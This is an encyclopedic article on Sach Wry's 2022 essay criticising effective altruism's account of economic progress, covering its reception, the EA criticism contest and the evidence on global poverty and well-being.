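# "The Wages of North-Atlantic Bias": Sach Wry's 2022 critique of effective altruism and its reception

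## The essay, its author and how it was received

"The Wages of North-Atlantic Bias" is an August 2022 essay by Sach Wry, an economist living in India. It criticises effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. Wry argues that the movement bases its picture of human progress on measures that suit rich North-Atlantic countries, and that nobody has shown this progress to be a net gain for everyone it affected.

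In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2021) describes effective altruism (EA) as a programme for rationalising charitable giving. Two Oxford philosophers formulated it a little over a decade before she wrote, as an application of consequentialism, the theory that judges actions by their results. Crary opposes the movement and complains that its supporters mostly behave as if they had no serious critics and expect sceptics to be satisfied with the fine-tuning of existing practice. By 2022 the movement had spread well beyond charity. Many of its members had become "longtermists", who give great weight to people not yet born and so to dangers that could end humanity's future. Members argue about these issues on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, where readers vote on posts and comments, and the votes an author receives add up to a total called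 karma.

Wry was an outsider to the Forum. Wry dates the essay to 20 August 2022 in the newsletter *Elite Scotoma*, named after the medical term for a blind spot. The subtitle there is a question about what a community of talented and well-meaning people might learn if they lived in the places they want to affect. The newsletter mostly criticises New York Times columns from the point of view of the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Other pieces from that summer are about abortion in America and how Black English and Indian English relate to standard English.

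Wry's short Forum biography describes "an economist hoping to transition to a career in writing" who would like to hear from editors. The profile shows 7 karma and one post, this essay. According to the essay, Wry worked as an engineer before turning to economics, and lived in Sweden and then the Netherlands, where the flatter distribution of incomes considerably changed Wry's economic opinions. Wry opens by explaining that the essay was written in the spirit of red teaming (deliberately attacking a plan or belief to find its weaknesses), and by professing a stronger belief in market capitalism than the essay would suggest.

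Sarah Weiler, a different author on the same Forum, did not write the essay. Weiler's posts deal with nuclear risk and, in July 2026, with an AI scenario called "Europe 2031".

### Two comments

Few people on the Forum responded. The post has a score of 8, which may come from only a handful of readers because established users' votes count for more. Two people commented, and Wry did not reply to either.

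One commenter approved in two sentences, calling the essay a good critique that EA should do more to address. The other wrote at greater length and agreed only in part. This reader saw a division in the essay between longtermists and "near-termists", who prioritise people alive now or soon. The reader granted that, over the short term, progress either has not happened or is more debatable than people think. The reader then blamed the poor quality of the debate on halo and horn effects, in which one good or bad experience of a thing influences a person's opinion of everything else about it. For example, somebody whose first encounter with progress was a vaccine will tend to think well of factories too. The reader added that discussions of progress quickly turn political, which destroys most of their value, and that the best argument for counting progress as negative is the risk of human extinction,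 above all from AI.

This reply is thoughtful, but it concedes a point Wry did not make. To support the short-term point, the reader linked to the technological stagnation hypothesis, which holds that innovation has slowed. Wry's complaint is about losses that nobody counted while innovation was fast, and a person could accept either claim and reject the other. The division into near and long term also fits the essay poorly, since Wry ends by hoping that readers will find the question just as pivotal for the very long term. The point about halo effects is stronger. It applies to both admirers and critics of industrial growth, and Wry's own remedy, counting the losses alongside the gains, is one way to guard against such effects.

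### The contest

Criticism of effective altruism could reach a much larger audience that month through the Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, which Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) had announced with $100,000 in prize money. Entries closed on 1 September 2022, twelve days after the date of the newsletter version. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided the money, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, provided staff support.

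The organisers thought good criticism was scarce. They reasoned that a company that fails its customers eventually runs out of money, but a charity can keep raising funds whether or not it achieves anything, so someone has to provide the missing feedback deliberately. They also worried that people in the movement hear mostly from one another. They said entrants needed no connection with EA, and they hoped to attract outsiders like Wry.

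Judges were to ask how far a piece had changed their minds about something important. Vaintrob and colleagues listed seven virtues they would look for, but said that no entry had to have them all. Wry's essay does well on some of these. The organisers wanted writers to be open about their confidence and expertise, and asked red-teamers in particular to flag that they were making the strongest case against something, whatever they actually believed. Wry does this in the opening lines. The essay does less well on two other virtues. One was focus, meaning a small number of arguments about a small number of objects, and Wry moves from poverty statistics to pollution, antibiotics, the word "developed" and East Asian growth. The other was to be "constructive and action-relevant", ideally by recommending a specific and realistic step. Wry's proposals mostly concern how the movement should read economics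 and what it should try to measure, and a grant-maker could not act on many of them immediately.

It is unclear whether Wry formally entered the contest. Writers could enter by filling in a form or by posting on the Forum with the contest's tag, which the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* page reserves for writing that critically engages with the movement's theory or work. Third parties could also refer work they admired in return for 5% of any prize. The essay's date and the phrase about red teaming are consistent with an entry. But the essay does not mention the contest, and red teaming was popular on the Forum that year. For example, a separate organisation, Training for Good, was running a programme that taught it.

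The contest drew 341 submissions. The organisers disqualified about 45, usually because they predated the March cutoff, and awarded $120,000 to 31 entries. Wry's essay did not win a prize, and no judge's assessment of it is known.

Even assuming Wry entered, we can infer little about the essay's quality from that absence from the winners' list. About one submission in eleven won a prize. Some 60 became finalists, but the organisers didn't name those that missed a prize because they hadn't vetted them well enough to publicise them. An unlisted essay may therefore have come close to winning or been rejected early. With so many entries, few judges could assess each one. The panel cast fewer than 800 votes in all, or about 2.3 per submission. Every submission received at least two votes, and the winners of the larger prizes received at least four each, but two or three judges decided the result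 for most of the others.

One entry that won no prize shows how much such a panel could miss. Its author argued that the movement's reliance on Bankman-Fried's fortune had created unacknowledged conflicts of interest. A judge later listed it as a near miss, but was unsure whether it belonged even there and was not persuaded by all of its claims. FTX went bankrupt that November amid allegations of fraud, and people in the movement spent a long time asking why so few of them had raised the subject.

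### Why an essay like this might go unrewarded

Several people connected with the contest commented generally on which kinds of criticism get considered. None of them was writing about Wry, and nobody outside the panel knows whether a judge read the essay, so their ideas cannot explain what happened to it. They do suggest the obstacles an essay of its type faced.

One panelist suspected that the more an entry attacked the movement's foundations, the fewer clear recommendations it tended to offer, a pattern that Wry's essay fits. The panelist's explanation was that laying new foundations and deriving clear actions from them are both large jobs, and few writers manage both in one essay. If that is right, a contest that rewards action-relevance will tend to mark down foundational criticism, even if no one intends it.

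The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a more pointed objection in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*. He praised the movement for asking for public criticism and paying for it, but he asked readers to look again at what the announcement told people the organisers would and would not reward, and at what this revealed about EA. He then listed 21 unspoken assumptions he saw behind it. On this view the trouble starts before any judging, because critics learn from the rules which questions are worth their time. This is close to Crary's complaint of the year before that the movement welcomes fine-tuning and little else.

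The results support Mowshowitz only in part. The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for a pair of posts, one of which fine-tuned existing work by rebuilding the cost-effectiveness model of the charity evaluator GiveWell and looking for its faults. But Lukas Gloor won $20,000 for a new framework for population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with decisions that affect who will exist, even though the judges found the piece very abstract and at times speculative. Two of the $5,000 prizes went to broad critiques of the whole movement by Michael Nielsen and Tyler Alterman, although the judges regretted that Nielsen proposed no alternative to EA and found many of Alterman's recommendations vague. Mowshowitz received $1,000, and the judges remarked that he made few recommendations that people in EA would find actionable.

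Foundational criticism could win, but Gloor wrote about population ethics, a subject the movement already argues about constantly. Wry questions the economist's account of how the world grew richer, which the movement mostly borrows from elsewhere, and none of the published winners took that up. One judge, who described their own politics as left-leaning, thought the contest lacked important classes of critique and would have liked more well-informed criticism from the left. The same judge considered an entry on demographics and power in the movement badly underrated.

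Another judge, who read 170 of the submissions, wrote about them in *What I learned from the criticism contest*. Most people made the same points, some of which had been around since 2011. The judge thought one recurring mistake was refusing to separate one problem from another, so that the truism that all causes are connected gets in the way of any focused effort. It would be a little unfair to say this of Wry's essay. A hurried reader could easily take its central claim that way, since it holds that nobody can judge the gains of one part of the world economy without looking at the rest, but Wry names particular channels, such as the pollution and the working hours behind imported goods, and cites studies that measure them.

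The most likely explanation may be that readers overlooked the essay. Wry was unknown on the Forum, the essay was long, and it appeared just as a deadline was bringing in hundreds of critical essays. Many decent posts by newcomers get little attention even in easier conditions.

The judge of the 170 entries wrote in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that really fundamental criticism shifts readers' attention slightly rather than persuading them at once. They notice a problem the next time they meet it, and after about three years they think differently and have forgotten the original post. The judge's favourite example was a 2012 argument between some Marxists and 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice, after which the two sides ended up closer than anyone would have believed. People may well change their minds this way, but this does not help in judging a particular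 essay, because a post that worked this way would leave the same record as one that everyone ignored.

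## The argument that progress has not been shown to be a net gain

Wry asks readers to consider that there is no such thing as a developed country and that nobody can measure net global progress without misleading shortcuts. Net progress means the gains from economic change minus the losses, counted over everyone affected. Wry objects that people who praise industrial growth have added up the gains and barely started on the losses, yet talk as if they knew the net result. Wry never claims that the losses are larger than the gains.

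### The Industrial Revolution on EA's introductory page

The essay begins with *What is effective altruism?*, a web page that the Centre for Effective Altruism used in 2022 to introduce newcomers to the movement. The page listed research on AI alignment as one example of EA in practice. Alignment means ensuring that AI systems keep furthering human values even when they match or exceed human abilities. To explain why this matters, the page suggested that human-level AI might transform the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The version archived on 2 August 2022 also had a graph labelled "Industrial Revolution". Wry, whose essay appeared eighteen days later, noticed that the graph had recently been removed but the comparison remained.

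Wry reads the passage as arguing that because the Industrial Revolution was transformative and AI is likely to be too, we should ensure that AI does only good. The writers mentioned no losses from the Industrial Revolution, and Wry thinks they seem to have assumed there were none.

This reads too much into an omission. The comparison was about size, and a person can call a change enormous without calling it good. The same writers warned that AI could concentrate power in a tiny elite or escape human control. One contributor to Asterisk's *The EA-Progress Studies War Is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue* describes EA as always worried about what could go wrong with new technology, while admitting that this is a massive oversimplification. Giving What We Can's *Beneficial artificial intelligence*, another EA introduction to the subject, makes the same comparison and acknowledges that industry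 increased our capacity to "produce (and destroy)" things we value.

Wry has better evidence in a footnote. Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead called the graph of output the "story of human welfare" in a prize-winning essay published on the Forum in January 2020, which does treat output as a record of how well people lived.

The argument is also stronger without the accusation about what anyone assumed. Somebody who worries about AI has good reason to want the losses included, because they show who might suffer during a transformation that raises average incomes. Independent experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General later made this point in the United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026). They noted that the Industrial Revolution eventually raised average incomes, but that for decades many people's living standards stagnated and working conditions deteriorated. They thought AI might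 repeat this pattern. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's introduction, still included the comparison in late 2026 but did not mention those decades.

### What economists find easy to count

Wry traces the omission to economics. Economists measure income and output because they are the easiest to measure, especially in distant places, and then come to treat them as the main goods. One section is titled "Looking for keys near the lamp", after the old joke about a man who searches under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wry imagines one person who has pills for allergies and for a newly named mental disorder, and another who has never had either condition. Anyone who values output above all will count the person with the pills as better off.

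This kind of accounting misses losses partly because many of them happen outside markets. Wry sets aside intangible losses, such as loneliness or the loss of "community", and focuses on material things that some people once got more easily outside the market. People used to pick fruit for free, or drink from a river whose water they now have to purify. If they don't purify it, they have to buy medicine. This spending raises output even when it only restores what people had before.

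Losses also tend to appear late and far away. An innovation first benefits a small group in one place, and while the benefits slowly spread, the losses build up where few people are looking. Wry calls antibiotics definitely good, but complains that nobody taught the first people who got them to use them sparingly. If a superbug emerges, Wry expects the worst damage in places where antibiotics have been scarce for decades.

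Comparisons across centuries are harder still. Wry objects that a poverty line of about $2 a day imposes on everyone alive in 1820 a rich-country idea from 2002 about what people need and can only get at a market. A teenage British aristocrat from a period drama would probably refuse to trade places with a factory worker of 2018, even with a longer life guaranteed, because they would be giving up things they value. Wry asks how sure we are that a peasant of 1820 would give up nothing, and how many people then had to work fifty hours a week all year round, plus a commute, or spend twelve years in education to have a chance at such a job. The thought experiment doesn't show that the peasant would refuse, but it does make it hard to treat a longer life and a higher income as enough to establish a net gain.

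Few economists would be shocked by this premise. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, told Congress in 1934 that one could scarcely infer a nation's welfare from its national income. The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* opens with his warning. The United Nations experts propose a dashboard of 31 indicators alongside gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy's output.

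But the same experts point out that GDP also measures free digital services poorly, and these are a gain. Near the end of the essay, Wry imagines being asked what things of real personal value the British model of economic life had brought, and can name only Wikipedia and a few online publications. These are largely free, so GDP mostly misses them. A full count could therefore raise the estimate of progress as well as lower it.

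### A queue of countries

The argument so far concerns how gains and losses are counted. Wry next makes a more ambitious claim about how rich countries became rich, which is that some of the losses helped produce the gains.

The usual account is structural transformation, in which an economy shifts from agriculture to manufacturing and then to services as it grows richer. As farmers become more productive, fewer of them can feed the country, and the rest go to work in factories. Wry accepts that this describes the wealthy countries well but thinks it leaves out the farm workers in poorer countries who met some of the rich countries' demand for farm products. When rich countries later moved out of manufacturing, they again found poorer workers overseas to take over.

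This process cannot continue forever. Each country that moves up needs a poorer one to take over the work it leaves behind, and countries that were still poor near the end of the twentieth century had no large, poorer population to take over their work. Wry cites the economist Dani Rodrik for evidence that the process stopped reaching poorer countries early in this century.

Wry argues that Americans and Europeans enjoy cleaner air and water mainly because they now buy goods whose production pollutes China, India and Mexico. Wry explains their leisure in a similar way, since their goods contain a great deal of embodied labour, the working hours spent anywhere in the world to make what a country consumes. The journalist Ezra Klein wrote in 2021 that the American economy runs on poverty, or the constant threat of it. Wry extends this to the whole world economy, arguing that prices are low in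 rich countries partly because people elsewhere were born into poverty and work for little.

Wry concedes that lower productivity in poor countries is part of the reason for these flows of labour, that no malevolent force is at work, and that trade would benefit everyone even in a more equal world. Poor countries can still grow by improving their productivity and institutions, but this takes money and skilled people, which tend to move to places that already have plenty of both.

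Wry says the pace of North-Atlantic progress clearly depended on the inequality of 200 years ago, but in the next sentence calls it unanswerable whether any region would have grown as fast if all had started with similar wages and political power. If we can't answer that question, we can't be sure the pace depended on inequality. This objection doesn't affect the more modest claim that rich countries passed on some of their work and pollution. Wry also assumes, without saying so, that poorer people rather than machines must take over the work that each country in the queue leaves. Where machines can do it, the last country is less stuck than Wry suggests.

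### Labels that suggest the work is finished

Wry argues that vocabulary is part of the reason so few people ask whether growth that helps one place harms another. The past participle "developed" suggests that a country has solved its systemic problems, but the United States still has food insecurity, functional illiteracy, child marriage, child labour and homelessness. Many poor countries have the same problems on a larger scale, which Wry calls a difference of degree rather than kind. People who divide the world into developed and developing countries assume that poverty is the main cause of such problems, so they overlook useful solutions from places they have labelled as behind. Wry suspects that the term "liberal democracy" similarly makes people slow to notice evidence that a country is no longer very liberal or democratic.

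This is the weakest part of the case against EA in particular, because the movement cares a great deal about differences of degree. According to *What is effective altruism?*, governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save a life, while insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life in a poor country for about $5,500. That difference matters even if America has not finished developing. Wry's own account of the queue also relies on a sharp distinction between rich and poor countries. The two claims are compatible if "rich" describes a country's position in a network of trade and "developed" describes a finished state, and Wry objects only to the idea of a finished state.

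### The village on the Konkan coast

Wry's main illustration is the grandmother in whose house Wry was born. She lived alone for decades in that adobe house, in a village on India's Konkan coast too small to be named on Google Maps. She bathed her four buffaloes as a parent would bathe a child, cleaned the house and barn, milked the buffaloes, and turned the milk into butter and then ghee. Then she walked around the village giving the ghee away. One neighbour brought her kokum, a fruit she dried for flavouring, and another brought coconuts. The only thing people never gave each other was mangoes, because everyone had too many. Nobody kept accounts, so Wry does not consider it a barter economy.

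A statistician who recorded only her cash income would find almost none and classify her as extremely poor. A more careful one would also price the milk and ghee, as national accountants try to do for food that households produce for themselves. Even then, the record would omit most of what Wry describes, such as her control over her own day and the neighbours who would bring her food without being asked. It would probably also omit the fresh fruit that poor children in the village got free. The fruit was less varied than what Indian supermarkets now stock, but included some kinds they do not sell.

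A hypothetical example shows how this distorts a measure of growth. Suppose a family picks fruit worth 50 rupees a day that nobody records. A factory replaces the trees, one of the family takes a job there for 200 rupees a day, and the family spends 50 of it on fruit. Its recorded income has risen by 200 rupees, but it is only 150 better off, even before subtracting anything for the hours in the factory or the dirtier river. The family may still have gained, but the statistic overstates the gain by a third, and the error would be greater if the family had previously got more things for free.

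Wry adds that such unrecorded giving may support the recorded economy. A woman in her eighties in Coimbatore "sells" breakfast to poor workers and seems to reject the profit motive. Wry wonders how many workers in global supply chains get by only because of people like her. If many do, shirts are cheap partly because of this unrecorded giving.

Several industries ended the grandmother's way of life in her last decade. Wry does not propose a return to it, and reports that the two of them often argued about the worth of electricity. The example shows that income can fail to measure things of real value, but not how common those things were. The grandmother had a house and four buffaloes, and a neighbour with neither might remember the village differently. More generally, in *Has life gotten better?*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky avoids diaries and descriptions of past eras because he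 worries about romanticising or demonising those eras on the basis of a few thin clues.

### How much follows from missing data

Wry concludes that anyone who ranks industrialisation above every other way of organising economic life must show a net gain, which requires an exhaustive global count of the harms. Wry thinks the networked global economy, or an improved version of it, would probably pass this test, but Wry would "like to see it in numbers please" before everyone commits to the same path.

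We can sometimes judge whether there was a net gain without such a count. Net progress is *G* + *U* − *L*, where *G* is the gains we have measured, *U* the gains we haven't, and *L* the losses we haven't. If *L* could be any size, we can't infer from *G* whether the total is positive. Usually, though, we have some idea of how large *L* could be. If *L* is very unlikely to exceed *G* + *U*, we can say that there was a net gain, with a wide margin of error.

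Karnofsky lists sixteen aspects of quality of life, from hunger to job satisfaction, and looks for consistent data on each. He writes "unknown" for romantic relationships, job satisfaction and a sense of meaning. He still concludes that human life has improved over the last few centuries, because nearly everything we can measure has improved or stayed flat. He guesses that the unknowns would show improvement too, at least in richer countries.

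Wry could reasonably reply that Karnofsky's guess works best if the things people measure are a fair sample of the things that matter. Wry's central claim is that they aren't. Governments and companies measure what they are trying to increase, so the things they don't measure may have improved less than the things they do.

Gallardo Albarrán (2022), in *Industrialization, health and human welfare*, describes a study with Herman de Jong that fills some of these gaps for England between 1760 and 1850. It combines income, life expectancy, working hours and inequality into a single measure of welfare. Annual working time rose over the period from roughly 2,500 hours to 3,200. Between 1760 and 1800 life expectancy rose by five years, but longer hours, falling real wages and growing inequality outweighed this. Welfare fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year, while GDP per person suggested a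 slight improvement. After 1800 wages rose and welfare grew by about 0.7 points a year. Over the whole period people became better off, but by a fifth less than GDP suggests.

The study supports Wry on an important point. Adding some of the missing losses turned an apparent gain into a loss for a whole generation, although over ninety years it only made the gain smaller. The study also counts against the idea that fuller data must always look worse. Health added more to welfare over the period than material living standards did, so looking only at wages would underestimate the improvement.

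The study covers only one country, however, and Gallardo Albarrán acknowledges that it leaves out polluted air and rivers. The losses Wry describes are mostly outside Europe. The choice of area can matter a great deal, as in the University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?*, where the verdict on workers' health depends on whether one takes a regional, national or global perspective. No one has made a comparable calculation for the whole world, and some of the evidence for one may not exist. In *Three wild speculations*, Luke Muehlhauser describes looking for measures of human well-being that go back thousands of years. He settled on six, but could not get the data he especially wanted on how people felt about their lives and on global rates of slavery.

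For humanity as a whole over two centuries, it therefore seems better to accept a wide margin of error than to suspend judgement, though suspending judgement may be right for particular places and generations. Counting animals could change the answer. Karnofsky calls factory farming a massive negative development and limits his conclusion to humans. Wry counts only people, so the essay omits what may be the largest loss, which EA already tries to reduce.

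The demand for an exhaustive count has two further problems. If Wry's opening proposition is right and nobody can measure net progress without misleading shortcuts, nobody can meet the demand. *The Pursuit of Well-Being* offers a more workable standard. It argues that the evidence we want about the past may not exist, but that we should still not settle for measures of material wealth alone. The burden of proof is also lopsided, since no one has counted the harms of the village economy either. Wry could answer that industrial growth displaces other ways of life, often without asking the people who live them, and that those who impose an irreversible change should have to justify it. That is a reasonable argument, but it is about who bears the losses and whether they agreed to them, so even a large positive total would not answer it.

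### What Wry wants EA to do

Wry's advice begins with a call to "impeach all received economics", but Wry considers the work of EA-aligned economists incomplete rather than substantively wrong. The critique asks the movement to be clearer about the assumptions and measurement shortcuts in the papers it uses. When Gregory Mankiw argues that European-style taxes would discourage innovation, Wry wants readers to ask what the government does with the taxes, and whether "innovation" includes a new flavour of potato chips. When Tyler Cowen presents South Korea or Japan as models, Wry wants readers to remember American aid, training and trade after the war.

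EA could act on this criticism immediately. Editors of an introductory page could add a sentence about the losses industrialisation caused, and a researcher could use a footnote to list the shortcuts taken in making a graph.

Wry's most practical proposal is to fund better measures, such as how much daily leisure people have and what they can choose to do with it. Karnofsky reports that working hours have fallen since 1870, but his data come only from richer countries, so funding time-use surveys in poorer ones would fill a known gap. Official interest has grown since Wry wrote. Kaushik Basu, a co-chair of the UN expert group, mentions growth in arts and leisure in the United Nations' *Secretary-General’s High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026). The UN opened informal talks among governments on measures beyond GDP on 7 May 2026. Its experts still list common measures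 of countries' effects on one another as work to be done, and Wry's global count would depend on these.

A related proposal is to ask people what they need and which of the things now becoming commodities they would rather keep out of the market. Researchers could put both questions in a survey, though Wry doesn't say whom to ask or how to weigh conflicting answers. Wry also asks who takes part in EA's discussions of such questions.

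The other remedies need more work before anyone could use them. Wry wants influential members of the movement to examine publicly what a good life is, and why the economic system deprives so many people of what their parents would have called one. They could do this, but it is hard to say what would count as doing it well. They could start from the 2022 version of *What is effective altruism?*, in which the Centre for Effective Altruism tentatively described doing good in terms of helping people to live healthy, happy and fulfilled lives in line with their own wishes, rather than in terms of economic output.

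Finally, Wry hopes that more talented people will work on improving the global economic system. The essay mentions Thomas Piketty's proposals for reducing inequality but does not choose a policy or institution to start with, so a grant-maker would have nothing specific to fund. Wry leaves readers with the question of how to divide resources between saving a life now, removing the systemic cause that endangered it, and narrowing the gap between the lives of those who need saving and those who can afford to save them. EA researchers could try to compare the first two by estimating how many lives each would save. Narrowing the gap is harder to compare this way, because Wry seems to value it even when it saves nobody.

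## What the evidence says about poverty, well-being and trade

The best-known defenders of the progress that Wry questions are Max Roser and his colleagues at Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics on living conditions. They base their case on health as much as income. According to the site's *The short history of global living conditions* (2016), the share of the world's newborns who died before their fifth birthday fell from about 43% in 1800 to about 4% in 2021. Life expectancy has doubled in every region. The share of people over 15 who can read has risen from 10% in 1820 to 87% now. These gains are hard to dismiss as a rich-country idea of what matters, since people nearly everywhere want their children to live.

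Roser also rejects the idea that some people's gains must be other people's losses. He argues that before economies grew, a person could usually become better off only at a neighbour's expense. The world's population has since increased about sevenfold. Without economic growth, that increase would have pushed nearly everyone into extreme poverty. Instead, the share of people in extreme poverty fell from nearly 80% to under 10%.

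*Growth and the case against randomista development* (Hillebrandt and Halstead, 2020) made a related argument to effective altruists. It criticised the habit of funding only programmes that researchers can test in randomised trials, such as handing out bednets, and argued that research and advocacy for economic growth in poor countries could do much more good. Such programmes do not explain why Denmark is richer than Uganda. Across countries, the income of the median person predicts nearly all the variation in poverty rates, and differences in targeted anti-poverty programmes account for at most 1.2% of it.

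Hillebrandt and Halstead agree with Wry on more than Wry's essay suggests. They list leisure, inequality, clean air and social connection among the things GDP misses, but disagree with Wry about how much these omissions matter. They say little about whether one country's growth harms another.

### The number and the share of poor people

Wry urges readers to open the paper behind Our World in Data's older poverty graph. In *Inequality Among World Citizens*, Bourguignon and Morrisson (2002) estimated how income was distributed among the world's people from 1820 to 1992. They divided the world into 33 countries or groups of countries, split each population into eleven income bands, and pooled the bands. They then counted the people below two fixed lines, roughly $1 a day for extreme poverty and $2 for poverty, in 1985 prices adjusted for differences in the cost of living.

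| | 1820 | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 1,057 million | 5,459 million | 5.2 times as many |
| Share in extreme poverty | 83.9% | 23.7% | divided by 3.5 |
| People in extreme poverty | 887 million | 1,294 million | 46% more |
| Everyone else | 170 million | 4,165 million | 24 times as many |

The share of people who were poor fell, but the number rose because the population grew proportionally more than the share shrank. Wry accuses Our World in Data of giving a flattering impression by showing the share. But Bourguignon and Morrisson report both figures, and they say that growth, though very unequal, helped bring the share down.

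The share of people living in extreme poverty is the better guide to a person's chances of being born into it, while the number of people is the better guide to how much extreme poverty there is. A rise in the number isn't a clear sign of failure, because it can happen when children in poor families survive who would once have died.

Wry writes that if growth since 1820 had been more equitable, the world of 2002 would have had a quarter as many poor people and an eighth as many extremely poor. Bourguignon and Morrisson estimate that there would have been 650 million poor people instead of 2.8 billion (23%), and 150 million extremely poor instead of 1.3 billion (12%). Wry's fractions are right, but the figures are for 1992, and 2002 is the year Bourguignon and Morrisson published them.

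The calculation behind this result assumes that every income in the world grew by the same factor, about seven and a half, over the period. In reality, the income of the poorest fifth only a little more than tripled, while that of the richest tenth rose almost tenfold. Because the calculation holds total growth fixed, the result doesn't show whether the world would have grown as much if all incomes had grown at the same rate. The calculation also keeps the inequality of 1820, which was already high.

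It also leaves open why the gains were so uneven. Bourguignon and Morrisson attribute practically all of the increase in inequality to differences in growth between countries. Between 1820 and 1950, income per person rose by a little over 10% in India and about 17% in China, against around 400% in the European countries where industrialisation began. The paper doesn't settle whether Asia's problem was too little growth, as Roser could argue, or whether Europe's growth helped to cause Asia's stagnation, as Wry could argue.

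The life expectancy figures also only partly support Wry's complaint that benefits reach one corner of the world first. Bourguignon and Morrisson found that average life expectancy rose from about 26 years in 1820 to about 60 in 1992, but had reached only 33 by the First World War. In that first century, Europeans and their descendants overseas gained nearly 17 years, and Asia and Africa almost nothing. This fits Wry's complaint, but from around 1930 the poorer regions caught up fast, and by 1992 inequality in life expectancy was back to roughly its 1820 level.

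### What a dollar a day can buy

Wry also objects that the poverty line itself is a rich-country idea, but its history does not support this. Moatsos, in *Global extreme poverty*, traces the line to a 1991 study that collected the official poverty lines of 33 countries and found that those of the low-income countries clustered around $1 a day. The standard therefore came from poor countries' own definitions, although economists in rich countries chose the method. The estimates Our World in Data uses also include the value of food that families grow for themselves, not just what people buy at a market.

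A better objection is that the same number of dollars, even after adjustment, may not buy the same necessities everywhere. To address this, the cost-of-basic-needs method sets a separate poverty line for every country and year. Moatsos starts with the prices of basic foods and computes the cheapest diet that supplies 2,100 calories, 50 grams of protein and 34 grams of fat a day. He raises the cost to allow for vitamins and minerals, adds an amount for needs such as housing, clothing and heating, and estimates how many people have incomes below the total. For 2018 the lines range from about $1 to $7 a day.

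With this change of method, the share of people in extreme poverty still falls over the long run. Moatsos estimates that 76% of the world lived in extreme poverty in 1820 and 10% in 2018. The number of poor people was almost the same in both years, 757 million and 764 million, because the population grew about as fast as the share fell. That number peaked at about 2 billion in 1995. Van Leeuwen, in *The Changing Shape of Global Inequality 1820–2000*, estimates that it fell from 1950 onwards, so the date of the peak depends heavily on the method.

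Moatsos's figures for India support Wry best. They put 65% of Indians in extreme poverty in 1820 and 67% in 1970, with some improvement and relapse in between. Over the same 150 years, the British rate fell from 80% to nearly zero. In 1970, it would have been reasonable to doubt that the Industrial Revolution had benefited India. By 2018, however, the Indian rate was 9%.

The nineteenth-century numbers are weak. Moatsos gives every region's 1820 estimate the lowest of his four quality grades, and before 1884 his price-based lines cover on average only 23% of the world's people. We can be fairly confident that most people in 1820 were very poor by this standard, but not that the figure was 76% rather than, say, 65%. The anthropologist Jason Hickel, in *Extreme poverty isn’t natural, it’s created*, objects to treating 1820 as humanity's natural condition, and a series that begins in 1820 can't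 show what came before.

The sharpest recent dispute is about the last few decades. *No, extreme poverty has not plunged since the 1980s* (Hickel, Sullivan and Moatsos, 2025) argues that someone with more than $3 a day may still be unable to afford the necessities where they live. Using the basic-needs standard, Hickel (2024) estimates that 17.3% of the world's population lived in extreme poverty in 2011.

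Much of this dispute depends on the estimates for China. Sullivan and Hickel calculate that an average of only 5.6% of Chinese people were in extreme poverty between 1981 and 1990, when the state still provided many necessities. Moatsos's earlier series gives a figure of 42% for 1990. He warned there that official prices in a planned economy can mislead, because shops may not have the goods at those prices. In a population of about 1.1 billion, the gap between the two estimates is around 400 million people, or seven to eight percentage points on the world poverty rate.

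Even with that large correction, poverty fell a long way. Moatsos's world rate was between 30% and 40% in 1990. If we subtract eight points, it was still above 20%, and by 2018 it was 10%. "Plunged" may be too strong for a fall of half or a little more in 28 years.

The World Bank now sets its poverty line at $3.00 a day in 2021 prices. The World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people, or 10.1% of the world, were below this line in 2024, and projects 9.8% for 2026. Its count for 1990 is about 2.3 billion, which is much higher than Bourguignon and Morrisson's 1.3 billion for 1992 because the newer line counts more people as poor. Wry found a rising number of poor people in a series that ends in 1992, but the number has fallen greatly since then.

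This fall is no reason for complacency. Most of it happened in China and India, and the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* shows much more modest progress without them. The fall has also largely stopped. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds the rate unchanged since 2019, and 3.7 billion people still live on less than $8.30 a day.

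Roser agrees about the second point. In Our World in Data's *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (2025), he projects that the number of extremely poor people will start rising after 2030, because most of them now live in economies that aren't growing. His main example is Madagascar, where the average income is below the poverty line, so even perfect equality would leave everyone in extreme poverty. This is a strong argument against relying on redistribution within Madagascar, but it doesn't apply to redistribution between countries, which is closer to what Wry has in mind. Roser acknowledges in a note that redistribution between countries is also possible.

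Wry's arithmetic on poverty is correct, and the complaint about presentation is partly justified. But the suggestion that the decline in poverty is mainly a product of North-Atlantic measurement is wrong.

### Income and satisfaction

Wry's second piece of evidence is a scatter plot from Our World in Data that compares countries' output with people's satisfaction with their living standards. Our World in Data concluded that people in poorer countries tend to be less satisfied. Wry saw only a very poor correlation, and noted that Bangladesh, Bolivia, Egypt and Tajikistan reported about the same satisfaction as the United States, Finland, France and Japan.

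These exceptions are weaker evidence than they look. In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) compared countries' average life satisfaction with income per person, on a scale where each doubling of income counts equally. They found a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is strong for social science, but it leaves about a third of the variation unexplained (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance that the richer of two randomly chosen countries is also the more satisfied is ½ + arcsin(0.8)/π, or about 80%. In roughly one pair in five, the poorer country would be more satisfied. With 150 countries there are over 11,000 pairs, so a few dozen striking exceptions are easy to find.

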